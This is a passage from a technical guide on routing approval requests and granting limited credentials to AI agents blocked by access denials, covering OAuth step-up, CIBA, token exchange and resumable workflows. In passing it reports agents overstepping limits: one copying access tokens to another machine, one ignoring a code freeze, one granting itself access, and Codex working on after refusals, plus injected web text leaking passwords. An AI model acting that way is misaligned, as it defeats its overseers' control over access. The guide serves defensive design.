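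In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate monitor records the agent's calls and tracks which files came from which data, without ever relying on the agent's description. If its records are incomplete, it reports the result as unknown instead of safe. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so even the part of an approval request that the system provides can omit the most important fact.

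The agent's explanation is still useful, because only the agent can give its reasons for choosing this route. The request should show this explanation below the recorded facts and label it as the agent's own account.

### Two requests for the price update

Suppose the company in the supplier-price example has no import queue, so the agent has to ask for write access. A poor request would be:

> The agent needs write access to the supplier database to continue. Allow or deny?

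The reviewer can't tell from this which records would change or how long the access would last. They also can't tell that the database has already refused the agent once. A better request would be:

> **For the owner of the supplier database**
>
> *Recorded by the system*
> - **Action:** change the price on 40 supplier records. The attached list shows each old and new price.
> - **Refusal:** the database returned "403 Forbidden" on the first change. The agent's token can read prices but not change them. All 40 prices are unchanged.
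> - **User's instruction:** "Please update these 40 supplier prices from the attached list." (Purchasing, 9:40 today)
> - **Largest changes:** three prices rise by more than 20%. The other 37 change by less than 5%.
> - **Undo:** the old prices can be restored from a saved copy, but this would not reverse orders placed in the meantime.
>
> *Written by the agent, not verified*
> - **Reason:** purchasing wants the new prices in place before Monday's orders.
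> - **Narrower options:** allow only the 37 small changes, or have finance enter the prices from the list.
>
> **Limits:** the access covers these 40 changes and ends when they are complete, or 15 minutes after approval. If nobody answers by 17:00, the agent stops and reports.
>
> **Answers:** approve all, approve selected prices, edit, ask a question, refuse this method, refuse the price changes.

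To make this possible, the agent has to submit all 40 changes as data that the system can compare with the database. The comparison also helps the owner decide which changes to check first. A tenfold price increase is probably due to a misplaced decimal point, and a reviewer is more likely to spot it at the top of a short list than in a script.

### Who should receive the request?

The price request has to go to the database's owner, who didn't set the task and can't judge whether the request fits it without seeing the instruction. The request should therefore quote the purchasing employee's instruction word for word. The employee should also get a copy so they can point out any misunderstanding. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

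Reviewers need to understand the material as well as have the authority to approve the request. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result supports choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the resource over their familiarity with agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends assigning reviewers with the right expertise, as well as rotating people between tasks, adding deliberate friction, flagging low-quality approvals and removing incentives to approve by default.

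The last of these is another reason not to let the employee decide alone. They want the prices updated, perhaps by a deadline, and any trouble the access causes in finance will mostly affect other people.

Owners are sometimes away, so they should name deputies in advance and specify what each may approve. If the owner doesn't answer within a set time, the request passes to a deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the agent stops. According to UT Austin's slides, an operator's absence never counts as consent. Some interfaces, however, treat inaction as approval. In the experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people overseeing a web agent approved its actions by letting a playback continue and objected by skipping. That may be acceptable in an experiment with fictional data, but an access request shouldn't be approved just because nobody was watching.

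For irreversible or destructive actions, the slides recommend approval by two people. This works well only if both are careful. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of bad requests would together catch 99%, but two who each catch 13.6% would catch only about 25%. Real reviewers probably do worse, because they tend to miss the same things and each may assume the other has checked.

### A2H as a routing design

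*A2H* (Agent-to-Human) is a proposed protocol that lets an agent find the right person and ask them a question. The registry mentioned earlier holds a "Human Card" for each person, with their role, areas of expertise, contact channels and current availability. The agent searches the cards and sends a structured message containing a one-line summary, the details and a set of possible answers. Adapters convert the message into a format such as an email or a Slack card with buttons, then convert the person's reply into data for the agent.

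The protocol has four types of message. The agent can ask for permission, ask the person to choose between options, ask for missing information, or send a notification that needs no answer. The agent waits for the answer to an urgent question, but for other questions it saves its state and suspends the task until the reply arrives.

In A2H, an agent messages a person when it has low confidence in its next step, when an action has irreversible effects, or when it has taken too many steps without finishing. An access denial isn't a trigger, so an agent that receives a 403 might keep trying until it runs out of steps, and only then contact someone. A workflow built on A2H should add denial as a separate trigger.

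The search would also need changes before it could route access requests. In the Kubernetes example, it finds Bob, a senior engineer whose card has the tag "approver". But the search doesn't require that tag, so if Bob were busy, it could return a colleague without it. For the price request, the search should start from the database and return its owner, then the deputies in order.

The A2H paper tests the protocol in only one simulated case, in which an agent based on GPT-4 repairs a service with a memory leak. The agent asks Bob which of two configuration files to change, and later asks him to approve a restart. Everything goes as planned. The paper compares this with an ordinary chat-based agent in a table of expected behaviours, but doesn't measure errors, response times or how often the search finds the right person. The case shows how the parts could fit together, but the protocol's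 benefits remain untested.

### Batching related requests

If the agent asked about each of the 40 prices separately, the review would take 22 minutes at the 33 seconds per decision in Hossain and colleagues' study, and the reviewer would probably be paying less attention by the end. A single request for all 40 avoids this. It can also show a combined effect that the reviewer could miss when looking at one price at a time, such as the same supplier's prices rising across every product.

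The disadvantage of batching is that a reviewer can miss one bad change among 39 good ones. A batch should therefore contain only changes of the same kind, to the same resource and with the same owner. The reviewer should also be able to remove individual items. Deleting a supplier's record needs a separate request even if it belongs to the same task.

Some systems go further and ask for approval of a whole plan. This is attractive because users are more willing to reject plans, but a plan often leaves out details that the agent works out only later. According to UT Austin's slides, approving a goal doesn't approve every reasonable way of carrying it out. A batch of 40 listed prices avoids this problem because every change is specified exactly.

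Saving all questions for the end of a task can also let an early error spread and force a restart. Salerno and colleagues cite a study of 48 people who preferred to confirm intermediate steps for this reason. If later work depends on an answer, the agent should ask as soon as it can describe the change precisely.

### Answers other than yes and no

If reviewers can only approve or deny a request, those who mostly agree with it have to grant too much or refuse something useful. The owner in the price example might want to allow the 37 small changes and check the three large ones, or correct a price before approving it. The system has to treat an edited request as a new one and ensure that the agent carries out the edited version. Tsipursky would also let the reviewer ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. A2H includes "Modify" among its sample answers, but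 the only expected replies to its permission messages are "allow" and "deny".

People also need more than one way to refuse a request. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several of Codex's requests during debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his decision. The researchers therefore recommend separate options for denying an action and for ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent told "you may not read my passwords file" could still look for the password elsewhere, but "do nothing that requires my password" would rule that out.

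In the price example, "refuse this method" would mean the agent can't have write access but may prepare the list for finance to enter. "Refuse the price changes" would mean the prices must stay as they are, whatever method the agent finds. With a short reason, such as "finance hasn't signed off on these yet", the employee knows what has to happen before anyone asks again.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Yan suggests that after several similar requests, instead of offering an "always allow" button, the system could propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. For supplier prices, the owner might allow changes below 5% from an approved list and keep reviewing the rest.

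## How can a person grant access without giving the agent a password?

Suppose the database's owner agrees to the 40 price changes. The next step is the credential handoff, in which a person makes access available to the blocked task. Pasting a database password into the conversation with the agent is the quickest way to do this, but it is a poor one.

A password sent to the agent in a message becomes part of the text the model reads, and probably part of the saved transcript and the software's logs. Hostile text on a web page could then cause the agent to send the password to a stranger. The agent could also use it for something the owner never intended, much as GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine. Deleting the message doesn't remove the password from every log, so the owner has to change the password to be sure the access has ended.

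A password also usually gives the agent more access than the task needs. The owner's login may let it delete suppliers as well as change prices. Because the database records every change under the owner's name, no one can tell from its log which changes the agent made.

Most of the alternatives build on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person authorise a program without telling it their password. The person logs in on a page run by an authorization server, which issues the program an access token with a limited scope. For an agent, that program is the client, the software that connects the model to outside services. The client can attach the token to each request, so the token doesn't have to be included in the model's input.

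The token is still a secret, because most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. But losing a token that expires after 15 minutes and can only change supplier prices does far less damage than losing the owner's password.

### Step-up authorization, message by message

Step-up authorization replaces a token that is too narrow with a wider one. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, sets out a procedure for this in its version of 28 July 2026. Suppose the agent reaches the supplier database through an MCP server, and the server has one scope for reading prices and another for changing them. The price update would then go as follows:

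1. The agent calls the price-update tool. The client sends the call to the server with its current token, which has only the scope `prices:read`.
2. The server responds with a 403. The response labels the error `insufficient_scope` and names the missing scope, `prices:write`. It also points to a document that tells the client which authorization server to use.
3. The client adds the missing scope to the ones it has requested before, so that the new token won't lose the ability to read.
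4. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The user logs in if necessary and sees a consent screen that lists the requested access.
5. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code. The client exchanges this code for a token with both scopes.
6. The client sends the price update again with the new token.

The client may retry the request only a few times before it must treat the refusal as permanent. It should also track its attempts so that it doesn't keep asking the user for access that never works.

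The server should name every scope the operation needs in one response. Otherwise the user could approve one scope and the retry could still fail because another is missing. A pre-release draft of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification also recommended adding related scopes that are often useful together, to save the user later interruptions. The July text dropped that recommendation. The change may mean more consent screens, but makes it easier to grant only what the current task needs.

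The grant in this example is still broad. `prices:write` lets the agent change any supplier price, and the consent screen has no option to limit it to the 40 on the list.

The consent screen also appears to the wrong person, the purchasing employee who started the task instead of the database's owner. If the employee agrees, a well-designed authorization server will refuse to issue the token, or the database will return another 403. The owner could first give the employee permission to change prices, but the employee might then keep that permission long after the agent has finished.

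Some agents, such as one that updates prices every night under its own account, have no user to ask. Under MCP, a client acting for a user should attempt step-up authorization, but a client acting on its own behalf may give up immediately. The owner of the nightly agent would therefore have to set its permissions beforehand.

### Gaps in client support

The procedure works only if the client recognises the 403 as a request for consent. Otherwise, the model receives an ordinary error and may look for another way to change the prices.

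*MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a failure that Soormally found while building an MCP server at the software company WunderGraph. He tested the server with the official example client from MCP's TypeScript development kit. The client first obtained the read scope, which let it read employee records. When it tried to update a record, the server required the write scope, and the client replaced the read scope with it instead of keeping both. The new token allowed writes but not reads, so the next read failed and the client replaced the write scope with the read scope. The browser opened new authorization pages in an endless loop.

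The specification at the time didn't make clear whether clients should merge or replace scopes. Soormally and his colleagues proposed requiring clients to merge them, and the July 2026 version does. As a stopgap until clients merged scopes, WunderGraph added a setting that makes the server include the client's existing scopes in each response. This stops the loop, but the response no longer shows which scopes the current operation needs.

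Other clients never began the procedure. A user of the code editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that it offered no way to approve a wider scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and consent again. MCP's Ruby SDK started the authorization process only after a 401, so a request that received a 403 for missing scope failed permanently. The project merged koic's fix, *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)* (2026), on 13 June.

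Servers need support too. In March 2026, *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposed that the TypeScript kit check a tool's required scopes before running it and send the 403 automatically. Without this feature, each server's developer has to write that check.

These are individual reports about particular versions, so they don't show how many clients still have such problems. An organisation can check its own client by giving a test agent a read-only token and asking it to change a dummy record. If no consent screen appears, the workflow needs another way to reach a person.

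### Is the person still there?

A token can still have the right scope hours after the person who approved it has left. Step-up authentication addresses this by prompting the person to log in again or use a stronger login method. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines how a service can request this.

Suppose the employee is allowed to change prices and logged in at 9:00. The database requires a login within the last five minutes for any price change. At noon the agent sends an update with a token that includes `prices:write`. The server responds with a 401, the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and a maximum login age of 300 seconds. The client sends the employee to log in again, receives a new token that records when and how they did so, and repeats the update. The server can also require a particular kind of login.

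Renewing the token in the background, as clients often do, doesn't help here because the login time in the token stays at 9:00 until the person logs in again. If the authorization server can't provide the kind of login the database requires, it should return an error. Issuing another inadequate token could leave the client in a loop of requesting tokens and being denied access.

WorkOS, which sells login software, says in its blog post *MCP* (2026) that MCP hasn't adopted this standard. An MCP server therefore has no standard way to tell a client that a login is too old. In the company's example, an agent deletes a production database using a token its user approved three hours earlier. The problem is worse for agents than for ordinary web applications because an agent can work unattended for days or resume a paused task the next morning.

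WorkOS also warns that confusing the two procedures can be dangerous. If a service requires a more recent login and the agent instead requests a wider scope, the agent may gain more access while nobody is watching.

But a recent login shows only that the person was there, not which prices they meant to change. In the five minutes after the employee logs in, the agent could change 40 other prices. WorkOS therefore recommends tying each approval to the user, a fresh login and the exact operation. To do this, the system can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details of the approved call, and refuse any later call with a different fingerprint. The approval should also expire soon and work only once.

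Bertocci and Campbell point out that after step-up authorization, a client may do better to keep its old token for routine calls and use the stronger one only where it needs to. The price agent could read with its original token and use the write token only for the 40 changes. That wouldn't stop an agent from deliberately misusing the write token, but a mistaken call during routine work would do less damage.

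### Entering a secret on a separate web page

Sometimes a service accepts only an API key, or the agent needs access to a third company's system. Suppose the new prices are on a supplier's website, and the company's MCP server needs the purchasing department's API key to fetch them. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines URL-mode elicitation, which lets the employee provide the key without showing it to the agent.

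When the client calls the tool, the server responds with a request for the employee that contains a web address and a short explanation. The client shows the employee the full address and, if the employee agrees, opens the page in a browser whose contents neither the client nor the model can read. The employee enters the key there, and the server stores it for later calls.

MCP also has a form mode, in which the client displays the questions and sends the user's answers to the server. The client can read everything the user types, so servers must not use form mode to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials.

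When the employee agrees to open the page, the client reports "accept" to the server, but the employee may still close the page without entering anything. The client then repeats the original call, and the server checks its records for the key. If the key is missing, the server sends the request again. An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol let the server notify the client that the user had finished. The July 2026 version removed this message, so the client checks by retrying. The separate Agent Client Protocol still has an optional completion message, according to its *Elicitation stabilized* (2026).

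Model Context Protocol also distinguishes "decline", an explicit refusal, from "cancel", which covers a closed window or a page that failed to load. It may be reasonable to ask again later after a cancellation, but the agent should respect a refusal.

The server must also verify that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent triggered the request, since a deceptive link could otherwise connect someone else's account. The employee therefore can't forward the link to the database's owner. URL mode lets people grant their own access, so a workflow needs another way to get someone else's approval.

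URL mode also doesn't limit what the key can do. If purchasing's key can place orders as well as read prices, the server can use it to do both. If the supplier supports OAuth, the page can instead send the employee to the supplier's consent screen. The server then receives a token with named scopes, and the employee can usually revoke the token without changing a password.

URL mode gives the MCP server access to a third-party system, but it doesn't change the client's own token for the MCP server. If that token's scope is too narrow, the client still needs step-up authorization.

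### Gateways that hold the credential

A credential gateway is a service between the agent and the systems it uses. When the agent sends a request, the gateway checks whether that agent may make it and, if so, adds the credential and passes the request on. An MCP server that stores a user's key and uses it on the agent's behalf is a simple example.

For the supplier database, a gateway could hold a token that can change any price, but the gateway would accept only the 40 changes the owner approved. This grant is much narrower than the database's own `prices:write` scope, so gateways are particularly useful for older systems whose permissions are too broad and hard to change.

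An agent that can't read the password can still misuse the access. If the gateway forwards every request, for example, the agent can delete every supplier record. The database should accept changes from this agent only through the gateway. Otherwise, the agent can bypass the gateway's checks if it finds another credential.

A gateway that serves many agents has to keep their users' credentials separate. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server must tie stored information to the right user and check any name the client supplies before trusting it. Otherwise, an agent could claim to be working for the database's owner and use the owner's token. The server also must not forward the client's own token to outside services, because the client obtained it only for the MCP server.

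A gateway that holds many credentials is a more attractive target for attackers, and a mistake in it can affect every agent that uses it. The gateway must also log which agent requested each change and who approved it, because the database may record only that the gateway's account changed a price.

### Approval on another device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a program ask someone for access on their own phone, even if they aren't using the program. This suits the price task because the database's owner isn't sitting at the employee's computer. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines CIBA for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The specification predates today's agents, and its examples include a bank teller who needs to confirm a customer's identity and a shopper who approves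 a payment on their phone.

The workflow sends the company's login provider a request with the scope it needs and an identifier for the owner, such as an email address. The provider immediately returns a reference number and contacts the owner's phone, where the owner logs in and approves or refuses the request. Meanwhile, the workflow can ask the provider repeatedly for the result, wait for a notice that it is ready, or have the provider send the token directly. An agent on a laptop will probably have to keep asking, since the other two methods require an address where the provider can reach it.

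The request can include a short message that appears on both devices, such as "Price update K7-204", so that the owner can match the phone prompt to the right task. The specification recommends keeping this message short and in plain text, so it can't list 40 old and new prices. The owner should therefore first receive the full approval request, for example by email, with the same code. Otherwise the phone prompt, like a bare "Allow or deny?", doesn't give the owner enough information to decide.

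Fernandez and colleagues also let the program suggest how long the request should stay open, which is different from how long the access lasts. If the request should lapse at 17:00 and the access should end 15 minutes after approval, the workflow has to set the two limits separately.

A provider can help prevent unwanted prompts by requiring a code known only to the user before it sends a prompt to their phone. This works at a bank counter, where the customer can give the code to the teller. An unattended agent would have to store the owner's code, creating another secret that could leak. It is probably better for the company to restrict which programs may request prompts, since each program must identify itself to the provider anyway.

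A token obtained this way represents the owner, because the owner logged in. It should therefore grant as little access as possible, and the log should show that an agent used it.

### Permission for one action

OAuth scopes are names such as `prices:write`, which can't express "change these 40 prices to these values". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, or RFC 9396, add a field called `authorization_details` for this. One of their examples is permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. For the price task, the field might contain:

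```json
[{
  "type": "supplier_price_update",
  "actions": ["change_price"],
  "changes": [
    {"record": "S-1041", "old": "12.40", "new": "12.90"},
    {"record": "S-1042", "old": "8.15", "new": "8.30"}
  ]
}]
```

The full list would have 40 entries. The authorization server uses these details to ask the owner for consent, and the database has to enforce them when the agent uses the token. The standard allows the same field in CIBA requests, so the owner's phone could show the actual changes if the provider's app supports it.

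The server may also grant only part of what the agent requested, and it normally reports what it granted. If the owner approves the 37 small changes but not the three large ones, the token can cover only those 37. The client must check the server's response to see what access it received.

The format of a request can also make it broader than its author intended. If one entry lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data, it covers all four combinations. A client that only wants to read contacts and change photos has to send a separate entry for each.

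The main drawback is that each service has to define its own types of request. `supplier_price_update` can't be used until someone has defined its fields and built the checks into both the authorization server and the database. A server must reject types it doesn't support. There is also no general way to tell whether one request is broader than another, because services define permissions differently. A "write" permission might include reading in one system but not in another.

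Even a detailed permission isn't automatically limited to a single use. An agent could use a token for a 45-euro transfer to pay the merchant twice if the bank doesn't record the first use.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, proposes a way for clients to learn what to request. Under the draft, a service that refuses a request can return the exact authorization details the client needs, ready to send to the authorization server. Services can also publish a description of each type of authorization detail they support.

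This would improve the price task's 403 considerably. The database could report that the client lacks permission for these particular changes, rather than that it lacks `prices:write`. The client wouldn't need the model to describe the permission, so the owner would be less likely to see a vague or misleading description. But the details would come from the call the agent attempted, so if hostile text had changed one of the prices, they would include the wrong price, and the owner would still have to notice it.

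To limit retries, the draft also recommends trying one saved token, then one new authorization, and then stopping. Saved tokens can be convenient, but they can be reused without another approval. In Zehavi's example, a token for recurring direct debits of up to $100 also allows a debit of $80. That suits a regular bill, but the owner of a price database may want to approve each list separately.

### Recording both the agent and the person

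Token exchange lets a system trade one token for another that is better suited to the next step. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways the new token can describe an agent. With impersonation, the token names only the person, so the database can't tell the agent from the person. With delegation, the token names both the person and the agent acting for them.

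For delegation, the workflow sends the authorization server two tokens, one for the owner and one for the agent. The server returns a new token that identifies the owner in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field. The database can then record that the agent changed the prices under the owner's authority. It can also apply different rules to the agent, such as refusing price increases above 20%.

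The new token can have a narrower scope and a much shorter life than the original; an example in the specification lasts one minute. However, a client that requests several scopes at several services is requesting every scope at every service. For example, a request for "read" and "write" at a test database and a live one includes permission to write to the live one.

The authorization server issues or refuses a token based on its policy and the tokens it receives. The exchange has no approval step, so the workflow needs to get the owner's consent separately. The server may issue an impersonation token, and it can issue a delegation token only if it has a token for the agent.

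Revoking the owner's original token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens that the workflow obtained in exchange for it. Unless the company sets up revocation to cover exchanged tokens too, they keep working until they expire, which is a good reason to make them expire quickly.

The record becomes less reliable when one agent hands work to another. The token can list earlier agents, but Jones and colleagues say this list is for information only. When the database decides whether to allow a change, it may consider only the current agent and the token's main fields, so it can't refuse the change on the grounds that an earlier agent was less trusted.

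Two proposals from 2026 try to improve this. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the current standard has no common rules for preserving and checking such a list as tokens pass between systems. It defines six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the list they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that different kinds of tokens describe agents in the same way and show each actor's type. At present, a database may be unable to tell from a token whether an actor is an AI agent or an ordinary program.

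Both are drafts by individuals, not approved standards, so a company that needs this now has to agree on its own rules with the services it uses. That is manageable inside one company but much harder when an agent works across several organisations.

### Logging in for a browser agent

These token methods don't help if a service offers only an ordinary website. In that case, some browser agents pause at the login page and let the user take over. The user types the password, completes any second check and then returns control to the agent.

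If the product keeps taking screenshots or recording what the user types during a takeover, the password can reach the model just as if the user had pasted it into the conversation. The product should stop both until the takeover ends, and the user should check that it does. URL-mode elicitation avoids the problem by using a browser that the agent can never inspect.

After a takeover, the agent gets back a browser that is logged in as the user, so it doesn't need the password. Unless the site requires further confirmation, the agent can do anything the user can do there. In the price example, that could include deleting suppliers. On some sites it could also include creating an API key, which might still work after the user logs out.

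Once the user has logged in and the agent regains control, the website can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, so this is impersonation in Jones and colleagues' sense. The recent login can make things worse. If the site requires a login within the five minutes before a sensitive change, the agent meets that requirement as soon as it regains control, whether or not the user is still watching.

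The safest arrangement is an account made for the task, with permission to edit prices and nothing else. If that isn't possible, the user can log in through a separate browser profile, so that the agent doesn't also gain access to their email and other sites. The user should stay for any change that is hard to undo, and log out at the end instead of closing the window.

### Comparing the methods

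| Method | Who sees the secret | How narrow the grant is | How it ends | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password pasted into the conversation | The model, the client and anyone who can read the logs | Everything the account can do | The owner changes the password | Only the owner's account |
| Step-up authorization | The login page sees the password; the client holds a token | Named scopes, such as all price changes | The token expires or someone revokes it | The user, and the client if the token names it |
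| Step-up authentication | As above | Adds no permission; requires a recent or stronger login | The login becomes too old | When and how the user logged in |
| URL-mode elicitation | The MCP server, or the outside service's login page | Whatever the key or token allows | The server deletes it or the issuer revokes it | The user's account at the outside service; the MCP server must record the agent |
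| Credential gateway | The gateway | As narrow as the gateway's rules | Someone changes the rules or removes the credential | The gateway's account; the gateway must record the agent |
| Approval on another device (CIBA) | The login provider sees the password; the client holds a token | Named scopes, or one action if combined with RFC 9396 | The token expires or someone revokes it | The person who approved |
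| Permission for one action (RFC 9396) | The client holds a token | Listed actions and values | The token expires; single use needs a separate check | The details the person approved |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | The client holds a token | Can be narrower than the original token | The token expires; revoking the original may not end it | The person and the current agent, with delegation |
| Browser takeover | The website, and possibly the agent | Everything the account can do on the site | The user logs out or the session expires | Only the user's account |

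Several of these methods work well together. In the price task, the owner could approve the 40 listed changes on their phone. The workflow could then exchange the resulting token for one that names both the owner and the agent and expires after 15 minutes. A gateway could use that new token to make the changes, so neither the model nor the client ever holds a token that can write to the database.

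That requires a login provider and a database that support all of these standards, and many companies won't have both. If the database supports only a general write permission, the company can give that permission to a gateway that accepts only the 40 changes on the owner's list. Setting up the gateway takes more work than pasting a password, but the company can reuse it for the next agent that needs limited access.

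## How should a paused task resume and retry?

The owner of the supplier database may answer an approval request in five minutes or after a weekend. By then the agent's program may have stopped, its access may have ended, and other people may have changed some of the prices. The workflow therefore needs its own record of where the task stands.

One way to keep that record is to put the task in one of eight states: running, blocked, awaiting decision, approved, refused, expired, resumed or finished. For the price update, the main transitions would be:

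| From | To | Who or what triggers the change | What the workflow saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Blocked | The database's refusal | The refused call, the error and the changes already made |
| Blocked | Awaiting decision | The workflow, after triage | The approval request, its ID, the reviewer and the deadline |
| Awaiting decision | Approved | The owner or a named deputy | Who approved, the exact changes and when the approval ends |
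| Awaiting decision | Refused | The owner or a named deputy | The reason, and whether it rules out the method or the result |
| Awaiting decision or approved | Expired | A timer | The time and any reminders sent |
| Approved | Resumed | The workflow, once the new access works | Which approval the task is using |
| Resumed | Awaiting decision | A check that finds a difference | The difference and a new approval request |
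| Resumed | Finished | The workflow, after reading the prices back | The outcome of each change |
| Refused or expired | Finished | The workflow | What remains undone, and why |

When a paused task resumes, the decision on it may be hours old, so the agent has to check that the decision still applies. A refused task can also resume if the agent has another permitted route. The agent can explain or withdraw its request, but it can't mark the task "approved".

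### Why software has to enforce the pause

An instruction to wait for approval is only text in the model's prompt. UT Austin's slides point out that the code freeze in the Replit incident was text the model could ignore, while the agent's credential worked on the live database. The slides recommend a check in code that rejects the request regardless of what the model decides.

Agents can also skip a waiting step without any hostile intent. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala recommends that the assistant's own connection only be able to check access, and that a separate service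 hold the credential that can change it. He adds that an approval record is meaningless if the agent can approve its own request.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, enforces the pause in the harness. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, when the model chooses a tool that needs approval, the SDK records a pending approval instead of executing the call. The call can't run until the application supplies a decision.

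This protection exists only where a developer has built it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that applications made with the SDK don't automatically get Codex's Auto-review. And if an agent can also reach the supplier database through a shell command, pausing the price-update tool doesn't block that route. Keeping write access out of the agent's credential until the owner approves blocks writes through both routes.

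### How frameworks store a long wait

Frameworks for long-running workflows can hold a task for days, but they differ in how much of it runs again afterwards.

LangChain's LangGraph framework divides a workflow into blocks of code called nodes. When a node asks for a person's input, LangGraph saves the workflow's state and waits indefinitely. When the answer arrives, LangGraph reruns the node from its first line. If one node sent the first price updates and then paused at the 403, resuming would send those updates again. LangChain therefore advises developers to make changes after the pause or in a separate node, and to ensure that anything before the pause is safe to repeat.

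Temporal, another workflow system, saves the result of each completed step. CallSphere, an AI vendor, gives the example of an agent that researches a report and then writes it. If the program crashes after the research, it goes straight to writing when it restarts. But a step that fails halfway isn't complete, so if all 40 price updates are in one step, retrying it could repeat some of them. Each update should be its own step.

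A program doesn't have to keep running while a task waits for approval. According to Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, Temporal uses no computing resources while it waits for a decision, and its timers survive a crash. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a workflow that can pause for months until someone approves it. In its example, the workflow validates an expense claim, waits for approval, and then processes the claim.

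The Agents SDK lets the application save a paused run as text, store it in a database and later continue it from where it stopped. If several calls need approval, a person can decide on some, and those can continue while the rest wait. The owner could approve 37 price changes and think about the other three only if the agent submitted them as separate calls.

Saving the state creates new risks. The saved state includes the application's own data, so OpenAI advises against putting secrets in that data. In the price task, the workflow should save a reference to the approval and obtain the write token only when it resumes. The software may also change during a long wait, and newer code may misread an older state, so OpenAI recommends saving a version number with the state and keeping the old version of the SDK available.

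### Resuming after 12 of 40 updates

Suppose the owner approved all 40 price changes in the morning and granted write access for 15 minutes. The database is slow and makes only 12 changes in that time. The connection drops before the database can confirm the twelfth, and when the workflow sends that change again, it gets a 403 because write access has ended.

The workflow's record now has 11 confirmed changes, one with an unknown outcome and 28 that it hasn't tried. It asks the owner for renewed access to make the 28 changes and to repeat the twelfth if necessary. The owner approves three hours later. Meanwhile, a colleague has edited two prices:

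- For item 12, the agent changed the price from $20.00 to $20.80, and the colleague then changed it to $20.50.
- For item 30, the agent was due to change the price from $5.00 to $5.20, but the colleague has already changed it to $5.40.

The workflow then deals with the 40 items as follows:

| Items | What the workflow knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | The database confirmed the changes | Sends nothing |
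| 12 | The change may have succeeded | Repeats it with the same idempotency key |
| 13 to 29 and 31 to 40 | It hasn't tried these changes, and the old prices still match | Makes the 27 changes |
| 30 | It hasn't tried this change, and the old price no longer matches | Asks the owner again |

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. The database stores the key with the result of each change. If the same key arrives again, the database returns the stored result instead of making the change again. In this case, it reports that change 12 succeeded, and the colleague's price of $20.50 stays in place.

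A price update needs a key even when it sets a fixed price such as $20.80, because repeating it is harmless only if nobody edits the price in between. Without the key, the repeated update would overwrite the colleague's correction. Repeating an instruction to raise the price by 4% would be worse, because it would raise the price a second time even if nobody else had touched it.

A lost confirmation can also lead an agent to create duplicates. In Roy Gabriel's *Durable Agents with Temporal*, an agent creates a support ticket but crashes before saving the ticket's number, so it creates a second ticket when it retries. The design in Biometric Update avoids duplicate access requests. If the system saves a request but its response gets lost, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number.

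For this to work in the price task, the workflow has to save each key before it first sends the change and reuse it for every retry, because a new key for each attempt wouldn't prevent the database from applying the change twice. The database must keep each key longer than the longest wait for approval. If the owner edits a price, the edited change needs a new key, and the database should reject an old key sent with different values.

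If a database doesn't support idempotency keys, the workflow could check the record's history before repeating a change that may already have gone through. Reading the current price isn't enough here, because $20.50 matches neither the old price nor the agent's new one.

### Checking the prices again

LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before changing anything that depends on them. The owner approved raising item 30 from $5.00 to $5.20. Since the price is now $5.40, the approved update would lower it. The colleague may have had a newer quote from the supplier, so the workflow shouldn't automatically choose between the two prices.

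The check and the change should be a single operation, such as "set this price to $5.20 only if it is still $5.00". If the workflow reads the price first and writes a second later, a colleague can edit it in between. The database should look for the idempotency key before it compares prices. Otherwise change 12 would fail the comparison, and the owner would get a question about a change the database had already made.

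It's less obvious whether one changed price should stop the other 27 updates. According to UT Austin's slides, a change in what the person reviewed invalidates the decision, and the workflow should prepare a new request. If the 40 prices are independent, a new request for item 30 alone seems enough. If they belong to one contract and have to change together, the workflow should stop all the remaining updates. The owner knows which case applies, so the approval should record it.

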